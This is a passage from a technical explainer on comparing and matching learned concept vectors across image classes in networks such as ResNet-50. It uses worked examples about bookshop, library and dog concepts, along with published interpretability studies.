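The same procedure can compare two classes in one network. The two dictionaries then come from bookshop and library images instead of from two networks. The researcher pools crops from both classes, runs them through the network once to obtain A, and solves two separate problems:

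A ≈ U_shop W_shop and A ≈ U_lib W_lib, with no negative coefficients

The similarity between a bookshop concept and a library concept is the correlation between their columns in U_shop and U_lib. Differences in scale between the two dictionaries do not affect this correlation.

The three example vectors can be put through this calculation. If a dictionary contains a single vector v, the best coefficient for a crop with activation vector x is (x · v) / (v · v). For five invented crops, this gives:

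| Crop | Activation vector | Bookshop concept a | Library concept b | Dog concept c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf in a bookshop | (6, 4, 0, 2) | 2.00 | 1.86 | 0.55 |
| Shelf in a library | (4, 6, 0, 2) | 1.86 | 2.00 | 0.73 |
| Shelf in another library | (5, 5, 0, 2) | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.64 |
| Bare wall | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Dog's coat | (0, 2, 6, 2) | 0.43 | 0.57 | 2.00 |

Over all five crops, the bookshop concept has a correlation of 0.99 with the library concept and −0.51 with the dog concept. Over the three shelves alone, the correlation between the bookshop and library concepts is −1. Both results are correct because the bookshop and library vectors both separate shelves from the other crops but rank the three shelves in opposite orders.

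A correlation therefore depends on the images used to compute it, and comparing two classes instead of two networks changes those images. In the original method, all the patches come from images that at least one network assigns to the same class. If the pool contains two classes, much of the correlation can come from the difference between them. A "bookshop in general" concept and a "library in general" concept might correlate poorly for this reason, even if they respond to the same shelves. It would be sensible to compute the correlation within each class as well, and to check how well the bookshop dictionary reconstructs library crops, since coefficients from a poor reconstruction mean little.

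A vector's coefficient also depends on the other vectors in its dictionary, because a real dictionary has 25 concepts whose coefficients have to explain a crop jointly. If the same vector occurs in both dictionaries, but the library dictionary also contains a very similar one, the coefficient will be split between the two library vectors. The cosine between the identical vectors would be 1, but the correlation between their coefficients would be lower.

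#### One concept that corresponds to two

Kondapaneni and colleagues describe a related problem. Suppose one network's dictionary has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, and another network's dictionary has a separate concept for each. Both networks encode the same information, but no pair of concepts matches well. If ears and snouts vary independently and by the same amount, the combined concept has a correlation of only 0.71 with each separate one. Cosine similarity has the same weakness. Adding the vectors for "spines" (2, 1, 0) and "wood" (0, 1, 3) from the earlier CRAFT example gives a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.65 to spines and 0.84 to wood.

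Kondapaneni and colleagues use regression to predict the coefficients of one network's concept from all the activations of the other network, with a penalty that keeps the number of channels small. They then correlate the predicted coefficients with the real ones. This usually gives a higher similarity than the best direct correlation, which they consider only a noisy lower bound.

The regression can't be used unchanged to compare two classes. Both dictionaries describe activations of the same network, so those activations would predict nearly any concept from either class, and almost every concept would count as shared. One could instead predict a bookshop concept's coefficients from the 25 library coefficients. If two library concepts together predict them well, the library dictionary contains the same information, split between those two concepts.

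#### A test with a known answer

Kondapaneni and colleagues checked their regression measure in a case where they controlled what the networks learned. They trained two small ResNets on photographs of birds and added a pink square of 20 × 20 pixels to some of them. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of a single species, the common eider, and so helped to identify it. For the other, it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it did not help to tell them apart. The first network developed a concept for the pink square that the second network's activations could not predict, and the similarity was about zero. But two other concepts from the same class, for the eider's black-and-white pattern and for water, had very high similarity.

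This is good evidence that the measure can detect a missing concept, at least a conspicuous one. A similar test for comparing classes could add the same square to images of two classes, train a network to use the square for both, and check whether the two dictionaries yield matching concepts.

They also warn against judging a match by the top images alone. Two concepts can have the same highest-scoring images but completely uncorrelated coefficients for the rest. The regression makes this more likely, because squared error penalises mistakes on the largest coefficients most. For concepts with low similarity, they therefore show the patches for which the prediction is much too high or much too low. One ResNet-50 concept for "barbell" responded to hands and arms lifting a barbell. The prediction from a vision transformer, a different type of network, was too high for weight plates and gym equipment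 and too low for people near the equipment. An analyst could likewise compare a bookshop concept with a library concept by looking at the crops for which the two differ most.

A low correlation may also come from images on which the concept hardly matters. Kondapaneni and colleagues tested this by replacing one concept's real coefficients with the predicted ones, rebuilding the activations and recomputing the logits. As the similarity fell, the logits changed more for important concepts but hardly changed for unimportant ones, however poor the prediction was.

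### The likeness of example images, judged by another network

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons using a network separate from the classifier. The method, SemanticLens, collects the images that activate a neuron most strongly and crops each one to the region that causes the activation. It then runs the crops through a network such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text and gives images with related meanings similar vectors. The average of the crops' vectors represents the neuron, and the similarity of two neurons is the cosine between their averages. On ImageNet, 30 crops per neuron were enough for the average to stabilize.

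Dreyer and colleagues use single neurons in their experiments, but they note that the method also applies to directions from a factorisation. For CRAFT concepts, an analyst could use the highest-scoring crops directly. The concepts can come from different layers or networks, because they are compared in the outside network's space. Text descriptions can be placed in the same space, so an analyst can also search for a concept such as "watermark" by name.

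The two concept vectors affect the score only by determining which crops are chosen. In the table of five crops, the bookshop and library concepts have the same three highest-scoring crops, all of shelves. If the average uses the top three, both concepts get the same description and their similarity is exactly 1, even though they rank the shelves in opposite order. The measure is therefore useful for finding concepts that a person would give the same name, but much less useful for showing that the classifier treats them as one feature.

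The outside network also determines which differences affect the match. For ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues used a small version of CLIP, but for a skin cancer classifier they also used a version adapted to images of skin lesions. Two textures may have similar representations in a general-purpose network but quite different ones in a classifier trained to separate them.

Dreyer and colleagues found an apparent case of sharing when they used SemanticLens to compare two ResNet-50 networks, one more extensively trained and more accurate than the other. The less trained network had a mop-like concept that it used for both "mop" and "Komondor", a dog with a white, corded coat. The more accurate network had a concept specific to the dog. They connect this with earlier findings that network components become more class-specific during long training. One example can't establish a trend, but it shows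 that a visual resemblance between two classes is not enough to predict a shared concept, since the photographs of mops and Komondors were equally similar for both networks.

### From scores to matches

A table of similarities doesn't yet contain any matches. There are four common ways to extract them.

With a **threshold**, two concepts match if their similarity is at least a fixed value. Yeh and colleagues used such a cut-off to remove duplicates. A concept can have many matches or none, and the result depends heavily on the value. Matches can also form chains. At a threshold of 0.3, the library concept b matches both the bookshop concept and the dog concept, but those two don't match each other, so it's unclear whether the three form a group.

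**The nearest neighbour** of a concept is the most similar concept in the other class, or in all other classes together. Kondapaneni and colleagues apply this rule to their direct correlations, keeping the highest value for each concept. Dreyer and colleagues average such highest values to measure how much of one network's knowledge another network shares. When used to list shared concepts, the rule gives every concept a match, however poor. For example, the nearest neighbour of the dog concept is the library concept, with a cosine similarity of 0.32.

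Under the **mutual nearest neighbours** rule, two concepts match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. This removes the match between the dog and the library, because the library concept is closer to the bookshop concept. But the rule allows only one partner per concept. If three classes have the same concept and the search covers all of them at once, at most two can be paired. Comparing two classes at a time avoids this, but if a dictionary splits one pattern into two concepts, one of them will still be left unmatched.

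**Clustering** pools the concepts of all classes and sorts them into groups, and concepts in the same group match. Huang and colleagues use this rule in ConceptExplainer, an interactive tool for people without expertise in deep learning. They set the similarity of two concepts to 1 if they are in the same cluster and to 0 otherwise. Clustering can cover many classes at once and doesn't produce chains, but this score discards degrees of similarity. Two concepts close to each other on either side of a cluster boundary get 0, while two at opposite ends of a large cluster get 1.

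For the three example concepts, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Matches |
|---|---|
| Cosine of at least 0.9 | Bookshop–library |
| Cosine of at least 0.3 | Bookshop–library, library–dog |
| Nearest neighbour | Bookshop → library, library → bookshop, dog → library |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Bookshop–library |
| K-means with two clusters | Bookshop–library |
| K-means with three clusters | None |

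In the last row, each concept has its own cluster. With a single cluster, all three would match. The number of clusters is therefore as important as a threshold's value, although it is harder to interpret. By default, ConceptExplainer chooses the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer the members of a cluster are to one another than to the nearest other cluster. Users can choose a different number, or switch from k-means to agglomerative clustering, which merges the closest groups step by step. Either change may alter the list of shared concepts.

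The matching rule also limits what a researcher can conclude when no matches are found between two classes. Huang and colleagues take the lack of overlap between "fire engine" and "white wolf" as a sign that the network separates vehicles from animals. A plain nearest-neighbour rule could not have produced this finding, because it would have matched every fire engine concept to a wolf concept. Requiring mutual nearest neighbours and a minimum similarity avoids forced matches and some of the chains, but it misses concepts that one dictionary divides more finely than the other.

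### The "Similar concepts" list on LENS pages

The class pages on the LENS website have a section headed "Similar concepts". Serre Lab's *Basenji (253)*, the page for a dog breed, reports 32 similar concepts between this class and others. The rule for counting two concepts as similar is undocumented. The LENS Project's method page explains that cosine similarity measures how close concepts are, but it gives no threshold or other condition for a match. The README file in the project's repository does not mention matching, and the project's home page gives no rule either.

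The page shows ten basenji concepts. At ten per class, the other 999 classes have 9,990 concepts, which makes 99,900 possible pairs. If the 32 are matched pairs, the rule accepts about 0.03% of them. At least one basenji concept must have several matches, so the list can't be just one nearest neighbour per concept. The rule could be a cosine threshold, or it could take a few neighbours per concept and then remove some.

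Without the rule for listing a pair, readers can't judge how strong the evidence from a match is. If the threshold is 0.95, the two concepts in a listed pair have nearly the same direction. If it is 0.6, they can be up to 53° apart, and most of their similarity could come from channels that many dog breeds activate. Readers also can't tell whether a class with few similar concepts has unusual features or has concepts that narrowly missed the cut-off.

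The method page also describes a two-dimensional map of the concepts, based on their pairwise cosines, in which nearby points are supposed to have similar directions. The map is convenient for finding candidate matches, but two dimensions can't preserve all the distances among 10,000 vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space, so the original cosine is better evidence for any particular pair.

### Wheels on four kinds of vehicle

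Vielhaben and colleagues tested whether concepts recovered separately from related classes are close together. They picked four ImageNet classes by hand: beach wagon, pickup, tow truck and trailer truck. In VGG-16, they used SSCCD to recover four concepts from each class, and four more from a combined vehicle class that pooled their images. They named the 20 concepts by looking at the images, and computed the Grassmann distance between every pair.

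The concepts were sorted by their distance from a wheel concept of "trailer truck". Concepts with the same name mostly ended up side by side. The wheel concepts were close to one another, as were the background concepts, and the two groups were clearly separate. The sorting used only the distances from one wheel concept, so it did not force the background concepts to be close to one another.

Vielhaben and colleagues then applied four closely matching wheel concepts to random test images from different classes. Unlike comparing subspaces, this shows where in an image each concept is present. A concept counts as present at a position if its angle to the activation vector there is smaller than the median angle among the activation vectors that defined the concept. The four wheel concepts marked almost the same regions, including in images of classes they did not come from. Window and street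 concepts gave similar results.

Of the studies discussed so far, this one gives some of the most direct evidence that concepts recovered from separate classes can respond to the same visual pattern. However, Vielhaben and colleagues judged by eye whether the regions agreed and report no measure of overlap. All four classes are road vehicles, and the test did not include an unrelated class with round parts, such as clocks, which could have shown whether the concepts respond to wheels or to dark circles in general. The combined class also uses images from the other four, so its matches with them are less independent than matches between separate classes such as "pickup" and "tow truck".

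They attribute the successful transfer to using subspaces, and argue that such transfer is usually not possible with one-dimensional concepts. The experiment can't support this comparison because it did not include a one-dimensional method. A CRAFT dictionary also yields coefficients for images of other classes, and this test doesn't show whether its wheel concepts would have transferred less well.

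A second experiment had a different outcome. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and recovered concepts separately from faces with and without the attribute "male". Both sets of concepts included a nose. They then applied each concept to both groups and divided the smallest angle in each image by the concept's threshold, so that a value below 1 means the concept is present:

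| Concept from "male" faces | Average on male faces | Average on female faces |
|---|---|---|
| Chin | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Nose | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Hair or hairline | 0.98 | 1.01 |

The male nose concept responded most strongly in the right place on female faces, but its average response did not reach the threshold. The differences are small, and the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since it is set so that half of the concept's own activation vectors lie above it. Still, the direction of the result makes sense, because encoding male and female noses differently would help a network tell the two groups of faces apart. Two concepts that a person would both call "nose" therefore need not match.

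### White fur and stripes

In ConceptExplainer, Huang and colleagues ran ACE on 143 randomly selected ImageNet classes in the 22-layer network GoogLeNet and clustered the resulting 1,211 concepts. The clustering matched white fur patches from the white wolf class with those from the Samoyed class. They consider white fur a feature that the two classes share in the network, and suggest that shared concepts can explain confusions, for example if a snowy background leads the network to classify a Samoyed as a wolf.

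The evidence for this match is the set of patches and the result of the clustering. The rule gives only 1 or 0, so it doesn't show whether the two concepts are nearly identical or just more similar to each other than to the rest of the pool. The patches are easy to recognise, though. In a user study with ten people who were not experts in deep learning, one participant described the first link between the Eskimo dog and the Siberian husky as "white-fur stuff".

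Huang and colleagues also used the tool to explore seven vehicle classes and found links between them for windows, the sides of cars, wheels and urban backgrounds. Vielhaben and colleagues had also found matching concepts for windows and wheels, using a different network and method, so these two matches are unlikely to be artifacts of a single method. The urban background is a weaker candidate for a vehicle feature, because it was influential for several classes but not for "jeep", and many of the jeep photographs show deserts or woods.

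In another demonstration, the two most influential concepts in one cluster were stripes from "zebra" and stripes from "lionfish". Huang and colleagues conclude that GoogLeNet has learned to use stripes to recognise both animals. Dreyer and colleagues use a very similar example to warn about their own measure. They write that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish are similar in meaning but may function very differently in a network that has to distinguish the two animals. For example, the network could rely on stripe width or the surrounding texture, and use separate features that an outside model would describe in almost the same way.

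The warning applies most directly to comparisons of example images. Huang and colleagues group concepts from the classifier's own activations, which makes it more likely that the network itself represents the two kinds of stripes similarly. Even so, their tool shows stripes having the opposite effect for "tiger cat", where the concept with the most negative influence on the class score was a tiger-stripe pattern. The pattern had entered that class's dictionary because ImageNet labels some images of tigers as tiger cats.

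## What a book-like texture shared by several classes suggests

ImageNet has no "book" class, but five of its 1,000 classes are closely connected with books: "bookshop", "library", "bookcase", "comic book" and "book jacket". Suppose a researcher recovers a concept dictionary for each of the first four, and every dictionary contains a concept whose top crops show a book-like texture, such as rows of coloured spines or covers on a rack. Suppose also that the four concept vectors match. This example is hypothetical, but it resembles the matches for wheels and white fur closely enough to test how people usually interpret such matches.

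The tempting conclusion is that the network has learned what books look like and uses this for all four classes. It's a reasonable guess, since Bau and colleagues found an airplane unit in a network whose labels named only scenes such as runways and hangars. The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The four vectors are close to one another.
2. They respond to the same visual pattern.
3. They are close because the network reuses one feature.
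4. That feature represents books.

Each of these can be false even if all the ones above it are true.

### Are the vectors close?

Four classes make six pairs of vectors, and checking only some pairs can show that each class matches the next without showing that all four match each other. If the cosine is 0.9 (about 26°) between bookshop and library, library and bookcase, and bookcase and comic book, the bookshop and comic book vectors could be 78° apart, with a cosine of 0.22. Computing all six cosines and reporting the lowest is safer.

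Serre Lab's *Book jacket (921)*, the LENS page for the class "book jacket", shows ten concepts and reports that none is similar to a concept of any other class. Serre Lab reports 32 similar concepts for the basenji, by comparison. If the matching rule is symmetric, as a cosine threshold would be, the pages for bookshop, library, bookcase and comic book cannot list a book jacket concept either. A feature for books in general should be active in photographs of book jackets, so the missing matches are some evidence against such a feature, though how strong depends on why they are missing.

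The network may represent photographs of book jackets and bookshops differently because they look different. A book jacket seen from the front has a title, a picture and one rectangular outline, while a photograph of a bookshop can contain hundreds of spines. If the network has separate features for covers and spines, the lack of a match between the two classes is correct.

But a shared feature can also fall short of the cut-off, which the LENS Project does not state. Suppose the concept vector of class *k* is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the class:

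v_k = s + t c_k

Here s and the vectors c_k all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and *t* is the relative size of the class-specific part. The cosine between the vectors of any two classes is then

cos(v_j, v_k) = 1 / (1 + t²)

With *t* = 0.5, the cosine is 0.8. With *t* = 1, it falls to 0.5, even though both vectors contain the same shared part. Class-specific parts of this size are plausible at the end of the network, where different concepts from one class tend to blend.

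The way LENS selects concepts may also affect the number of matches. If the site compares only the ten concepts it shows for each class, it would never compare a book concept that contributes little to the "book jacket" score. ImageNet also includes over a hundred dog breeds, so a basenji concept for short fur or pointed ears has many more potential matches than a book jacket concept. The difference between 32 and none may therefore partly reflect ImageNet's choice of classes.

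A researcher could narrow down these explanations by using the bookshop dictionary to compute coefficients for book jacket photographs. High coefficients for the bookshop's book concept would suggest that the two classes share something that the comparison of separate dictionaries missed. Coefficients near zero would suggest that the classes have separate features.

### Do they respond to the same pattern?

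Suppose that all six cosines among the other four classes are high. Whether the vectors also respond alike depends on the images. If each vector scores a crop by its dot product with the crop's activation vector, the correlation between the scores of two vectors u and v is

corr(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, a table of how much each channel varies over the crops and how the channels vary together. The correlation is guaranteed to equal the cosine only if the crops vary equally in every direction, which real photographs don't do.

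Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 can be split into a part they share and a part in which they are exactly opposite. Suppose the crops vary independently along these two parts. If they vary equally along both, the correlation is 0.8. If their standard deviation is three times as large along the opposite part, the correlation is 0. This could happen in a set that contains only full bookshelves, because the shared part would be almost constant there, much as it was for the three shelves in the earlier table of five crops.

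The test set should therefore include books and things that resemble them, and the researcher should check whether the vectors agree on each kind separately. If the bookshop vector responds to a shelf of records and the library vector does not, the two respond to different patterns.

### Is it one feature?

Vectors that pass this test may still combine several features of the network. Books in bookshops, libraries and bookcases nearly always stand on shelves. Suppose the network has separate features for spines and for wood, and that in every crop of a class the strength of wood is *r* times the strength of spines, which is U_i for crop *i*. The activation vector of the crop is then

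A_i ≈ U_i W_spines + r U_i W_wood = U_i (W_spines + r W_wood)

A single concept vector, the sum in brackets, describes all the crops as well as separate vectors for books and shelves would, so the factorisation can return the mixture as one concept.

The earlier vectors for spines, (2, 1, 0), and wood, (0, 1, 3), show how this affects a comparison. The proportions below are invented.

| Class | Mixture in its photographs | Concept vector |
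|---|---|---|
| Bookshop | Equal parts spines and wood | (2, 2, 3) |
| Library | Twice as much wood as spines | (2, 3, 6) |
| Comic book | Spines only | (2, 1, 0) |

The cosine between the bookshop and library vectors is 0.97, but 18 of the 28 points in their dot product come from the third channel, which only wood activates. Much of this "book" match is therefore a match between shelves. The comic book vector has a cosine of 0.65 with the bookshop vector and 0.45 with the library vector, although all three classes contain the same spine feature, because their other features differ. Such differences could also have hidden a real connection between book jackets and bookshops.

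To separate books from shelves, the researcher needs to add crops that contain one without the other, such as empty shelves and books on a table, and factorise the larger set again. If this produces one vector for books and one for shelves, the original concept was a mixture of the two. The researcher can then check which vector accounts for the match.

#### Photographs with several objects and one label

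ImageNet's labels provide another explanation for the match. Annotators saw a photograph with one candidate label and confirmed or rejected it, without knowing what the other 999 classes were. An annotator shown a room full of bookcases would have had equally good reason to confirm "library" or "bookcase". Roughly a fifth of ImageNet's images show more than one kind of object.

The dictionaries for bookshop, library and bookcase may therefore come from very similar photographs with different labels. If so, the match shows that the network produces similar activation vectors for similar pictures. This is a kind of reuse, but we would expect it from almost any working network, and it is weak evidence that the network recognises books in different surroundings.

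Classifiers can also depend on objects that the label doesn't name. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, identified such cases in a standard ResNet-50 and added a small amount of noise to the regions that showed the other object. They report that accuracy dropped by 46% for "space bar" when the noise covered the other keys, 42% for "band aid" when it covered fingers, and 22% for "potter's wheel" when it covered the vase. Computer keyboards and vases have ImageNet classes of their own. Noise may disturb a network in ways other than hiding an object, so the test needs a control that adds noise of the same strength and extent elsewhere in the picture. Still, the size of the drops makes it plausible that a "bookcase" score depends heavily on books, and that this is why a book concept appears in that class's dictionary.

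In *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to find problematic photographs automatically by flagging images whose coefficients for a concept fall outside the usual range. The flagged images included one with both a shovel and a lawn mower, and another with both a coffee mug and a goblet. The method flagged 22% of 1,000 random validation images. Inception-V3 classified 73% of the flagged images correctly, compared with 78% of the rest.

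This approach would probably miss the overlap between the book classes. A bookcase full of books is a typical bookcase, so its coefficients would not stand out. The researcher would have to check each photograph against all five classes, remove those that fit more than one, and repeat the factorisation and matching. If the book concepts still match, overlapping photographs do not fully explain the match. However, few photographs of library interiors lack bookcases, so the remaining set might be too small or too unusual to represent the class.

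### How a concept gets its name

Even if the network reuses one feature, a person chose the word "books" for it. The LENS class pages identify concepts only by number, so viewers have to name them using the synthetic image and ten top crops.

The LENS Project's home page uses "espresso" as an example and lists black coffee, foam, latte art patterns and "handle (a bias)". The algorithm supplied neither the word "handle", which is an interpretation of the pictures, nor "a bias", which adds a judgement that handles are not part of espresso. If the crops also show the cup's rim or the machine's metal, someone else could have chosen a different name and perhaps reached a different judgement about bias.

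ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class on average, so ten crops come from less than 1% of a class's photographs. They show the concept only at its strongest. A vector that responds most strongly to rows of books might also respond fairly well to folders, boxes of cereal and organ pipes, and the top crops would not show this.

Optimisation finds a synthetic image that activates the vector strongly, but other images might do so equally well. If the vector combines books and shelves, the image may show only one of them clearly. The optimiser can also produce pictures unlike any photograph, and the network may process these differently from photographs of real shelves. Comparing the activation vectors of the synthetic image and the top crops at several earlier layers can help check for this. If the vectors are very different until the last layer, the synthetic image is poor evidence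 of what the network responds to in the crops.

Singla and Feizi's project provides a real example of how people interpret the same pictures of books. The project had crowd workers examine single neurons at the end of an adversarially robust network, meaning one trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. In Salient ImageNet's *Feature 1072*, five workers describe a neuron for the bookshop class:

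| Worker's explanation, in short | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Books on shelves, preferably seen straight on | 5 |
| Books in the bookshop | 4 |
| Many books on a rack | 4 |
| The bookshop | 5 |
| The shelf | 4 |

All five workers were confident in choosing "Main Object" as the neuron's main focus, but their explanations range from a particular view of books to a piece of furniture. They could still agree on the category because of how the task was set up. Salient ImageNet used their answers to decide whether a feature is core or spurious for a class, and for "bookshop" that decision is the same whether the neuron responds to books or to shelves. Which of the two it responds to matters a great deal, however, when comparing classes.

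The word "shelves" also appears in Salient ImageNet's *Feature 1990*, which concerns a different neuron and the shoe shop class. One worker thought the neuron focused on the shelves, and another thought it focused on the items in the shop. If the bookshop neuron responds to shelves in general, it should also be active for photographs of shoe shops. The descriptions don't show whether it is, but a researcher could check by running those photographs through the network.

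### Why agreement among people does not validate a name

Asking more people doesn't solve the problem by itself. Graziani and colleagues took one concept from each of ten ImageNet classes, using a late layer of Inception-V3, and tested them with 30 participants. For each concept, the participants saw five image regions, four from that concept and one from an irrelevant concept. They identified the intruder 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a second task, they named concepts after seeing regions from three images, and Graziani and colleagues counted every name as correct. The participants then said whether they agreed with the names others had given, and agreement was above 91% for every question.

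These results show that the concepts are coherent to people, an achievement for a method that uses no concept labels, but they don't show that the names describe what the network responds to. Suppose the test included the book concept, with four crops of full bookshelves and one of a dog's coat as the intruder. Participants would choose the dog whether they thought the concept was books, vertical stripes, shelving or indoor scenes, so even an accuracy of 1.0 wouldn't distinguish between these interpretations.

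The agreement about names has a similar weakness. All the participants look at the same few regions, which the method selected for their high scores, and people tend to describe pictures by the objects in them. If 30 people write "books", that is strong evidence of what people see in the pictures, but it isn't 30 independent observations of the network. A name can also be judged correct only against a reference answer, which comes from a person who has looked at similar pictures. It is also easier to accept a name someone else suggests than to come up with the same one, which may be why agreement was so much lower in the ACE study, where participants had to choose their own words.

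Graziani and colleagues also tested whether the concepts matter to the network by hiding the pixels where a concept was strongest. Performance fell for about 400 of the 1,000 classes when they hid the most relevant concept, and for 962 when they hid the top five. This is evidence that the regions are important. But book spines, the edges between them and the front of the shelf are all in roughly the same place, so hiding the region removes all three and doesn't show which one the concept should be named after.

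A name is more convincing if it helps people predict new responses. Participants could look at the top crops, write a name, and then guess which of two new images has the higher coefficient. The pairs would include near misses, such as books against records, or books on grass against an empty bookcase. If people who wrote "books" predict the coefficients better than people who wrote "shelves", the first name is more accurate, even if more participants preferred the second.

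### Is it a texture?

Calling the concept a "book-like texture" is also an assumption, because the concept vector could depend on either a bookcase's texture or its shape. A texture is a local pattern that repeats, so patches cut from different places should look much the same. A bookcase's shape is a rectangular frame with evenly spaced horizontal boards.

Earlier research gives a reason to expect texture. Experiments published in 2018 led many researchers to describe image classifiers as biased towards texture, and Graziani and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of deep networks. Other researchers have challenged the claim, including in 2025, so it is better treated as disputed than as an established property of ResNet-50. Even a general preference for texture would not show what a particular concept vector responds to. A network could favour texture when texture and shape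 indicate different classes, and still have many features for shape.

The researcher can test whether the book vector responds to local texture or to the layout of the bookcase by cutting each crop into a four-by-four grid of tiles and shuffling them. Each tile will still contain pieces of several spines, but the layout will be lost. If the coefficient hardly changes, the vector mainly responds to local texture, whereas a sharp fall means the arrangement matters. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the tiles meet, so the comparison should include unshuffled crops with thin lines drawn along the same grid. Repeating the test with larger and smaller tiles would show how large an intact piece of the pattern must be to keep the coefficient high.

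### Test images for the rival readings

The rival readings of the book concept are hard to tell apart in ordinary bookshop photographs, which usually show books, repeated vertical edges and shelves together indoors. Test images can separate these features. The table shows whether the vector should respond strongly under each reading.

| Test image | Books | Repeated vertical edges | Shelving | Indoor scene |
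|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records on a shelf in a living room | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Striped fabric, close up | No | Yes | No | No |
| Single closed book on grass | Yes | No | No | No |
| Row of upright books on grass | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shoes on shelves in a shop | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Empty bookcase in a garden | No | No | Yes | No |
| Armchair in a living room | No | No | No | Yes |

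No single image is enough to establish which reading is right. A strong response to records is evidence against a feature specific to books, but it doesn't distinguish between the other readings. The striped fabric and the closed book are more informative because, for each, only one reading predicts a strong response. A photograph of a full bookshelf turned by 90° would also be useful because it still shows books, but with their long edges horizontal.

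A network trained on ordinary photographs may respond unpredictably to unusual pictures, such as a bookcase in a garden. ImageNet's own classes provide more familiar images. Radiators and picket fences have repeated vertical edges, while shoe shops and grocery stores have shelves without many books. The researcher should use many images of each kind and crop them to the same size as the crops in the factorisation. The researcher should also compare their coefficients with those of random crops from the whole dataset, to judge whether a coefficient of, say, 0.4 is high.

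The list of matching classes can serve as an easy first test. A concept for shelving should also match concepts from shoe shop and grocery store, and one for vertical edges should match concepts from radiator or picket fence. If the matches include comic book but none of these classes, it becomes more likely that the concept represents books. But a missing match can have many causes, as the book jacket page shows, so the coefficients on test images are better evidence.

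With enough images, the researcher can estimate the contribution of each property. Let B, E, S and I be 1 if an image contains books, repeated vertical edges, shelving or an indoor scene, and 0 otherwise. A regression then fits the score of each image as

score = β₀ + β_B B + β_E E + β_S S + β_I I + β_BE (B × E) + error

A large β_B means that books raise the score even when they don't form a row of vertical edges. A large β_S means the same for shelves. The product B × E is 1 only for images with both books and repeated vertical edges, so β_BE measures the response to rows of spines beyond the separate effects of books and edges. The estimates are useful only if the properties vary separately in the test set. In a set of ordinary bookshop photographs, all four would nearly always be 1, and the regression could not separate their effects.

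The researcher should fit the regression separately for the bookshop, library, bookcase and comic book vectors. If β_BE is large for the first three and their other effects are small, those vectors respond to rows of spines, and "books" is too broad a name for what they share, even though these classes have the best reasons to match. If the comic book vector instead has a large β_B, it responds to books more generally, including closed ones. If β_S is large for all except comic book, "shelving" is the better name for what the other three share, because they respond mostly to furniture rather than books.

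## False matches and missed matches

A matching rule can fail in two ways. In a false match, two concept vectors pass the rule but do not represent a shared feature of the network. In a missed match, the classes share a feature, but no pair of vectors passes. Either error can have many causes, and reducing one error can make the other more frequent. Giving a concept the wrong name, such as "books" for shelving, is a separate problem, because the match may still be correct.

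### A common offset

The bookshop concept a = (3, 2, 0, 1) and the dog concept c = (0, 1, 3, 1) from the earlier example have a cosine similarity of 0.24. If we add 2 to every entry of both, the vectors become (5, 4, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 5, 3), and their cosine is

(5×2 + 4×3 + 2×5 + 3×3) / (√54 × √47) = 41 / 50.4 ≈ 0.81

The two concepts still differ by the same amount in every channel, but both now also point towards (1, 1, 1, 1). The same offset raises the cosine between the bookshop and library concepts only from 0.93 to 0.98. A threshold of 0.8 would have separated the good match from the bad one before the offset, but both pairs now exceed it.

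Offsets like this are plausible in real networks. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, describe each activation vector as a sum of concepts and noise plus one vector that is constant across all positions and images. They point out that non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT uses, has no term for this constant. CRAFT's concept vectors therefore have to include any offset, in both the bookshop and dog dictionaries.

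The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average activation vector. With CRAFT vectors, plain subtraction is unreliable because their lengths are arbitrary, and the direction of the result depends on the length. It is safer to remove from each concept vector v its part along the average activation vector m:

v − ((v · m) / (m · m)) m

If m points along (1, 1, 1, 1), the cosine becomes 0.80 for bookshop and library and −0.92 for bookshop and dog, with or without the added offset. The average should come from images of many classes, because an average over bookshop images would contain books. Even then, centring lowers the cosine for the good match, bookshop and library, from 0.93 to 0.80, so a threshold chosen for uncentred vectors may be too strict for centred ones.

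#### Channels on different scales

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, describe a different problem, in recommendation models. These models learn a vector for each user and each item and use dot products to predict what a user will choose. Suppose we multiply the first entry of every item vector by 10 and divide the first entry of every user vector by 10. The predictions stay the same, but the cosines between items change. Steck and colleagues show that one common training objective allows such rescaling. One allowed rescaling even makes every item vector perpendicular to every other item vector.

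In CRAFT, the corresponding freedom changes only the length of a whole concept vector, so it doesn't affect matching. But the network's channels have a similar freedom that does. Multiplying the fourth channel of the example by 5 and dividing every class's weight for that channel by 5 leaves all the logits unchanged, but raises the cosine between the bookshop and dog concepts from 0.24 to 0.74. A researcher can guard against this by dividing each channel by its standard deviation over a broad set of images before comparing vectors. Standardising the data is also one of the remedies Steck and colleagues suggest.

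*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the ambiguity disappears if the vectors are constrained to length 1 and the training objective suits this constraint. ResNet-50 computes its logits from activation vectors of any length, so the ambiguity remains here.

### What unrelated concepts score by chance

A cosine of 0.6 may sound high, but it means little until we know what unrelated concepts score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, address this problem for comparisons between whole networks. They shuffle the images for one network, so that its activation vectors no longer correspond to those of the other, and compute the similarity again. After *K* shuffles, the p-value of the original similarity is

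p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (K + 1)

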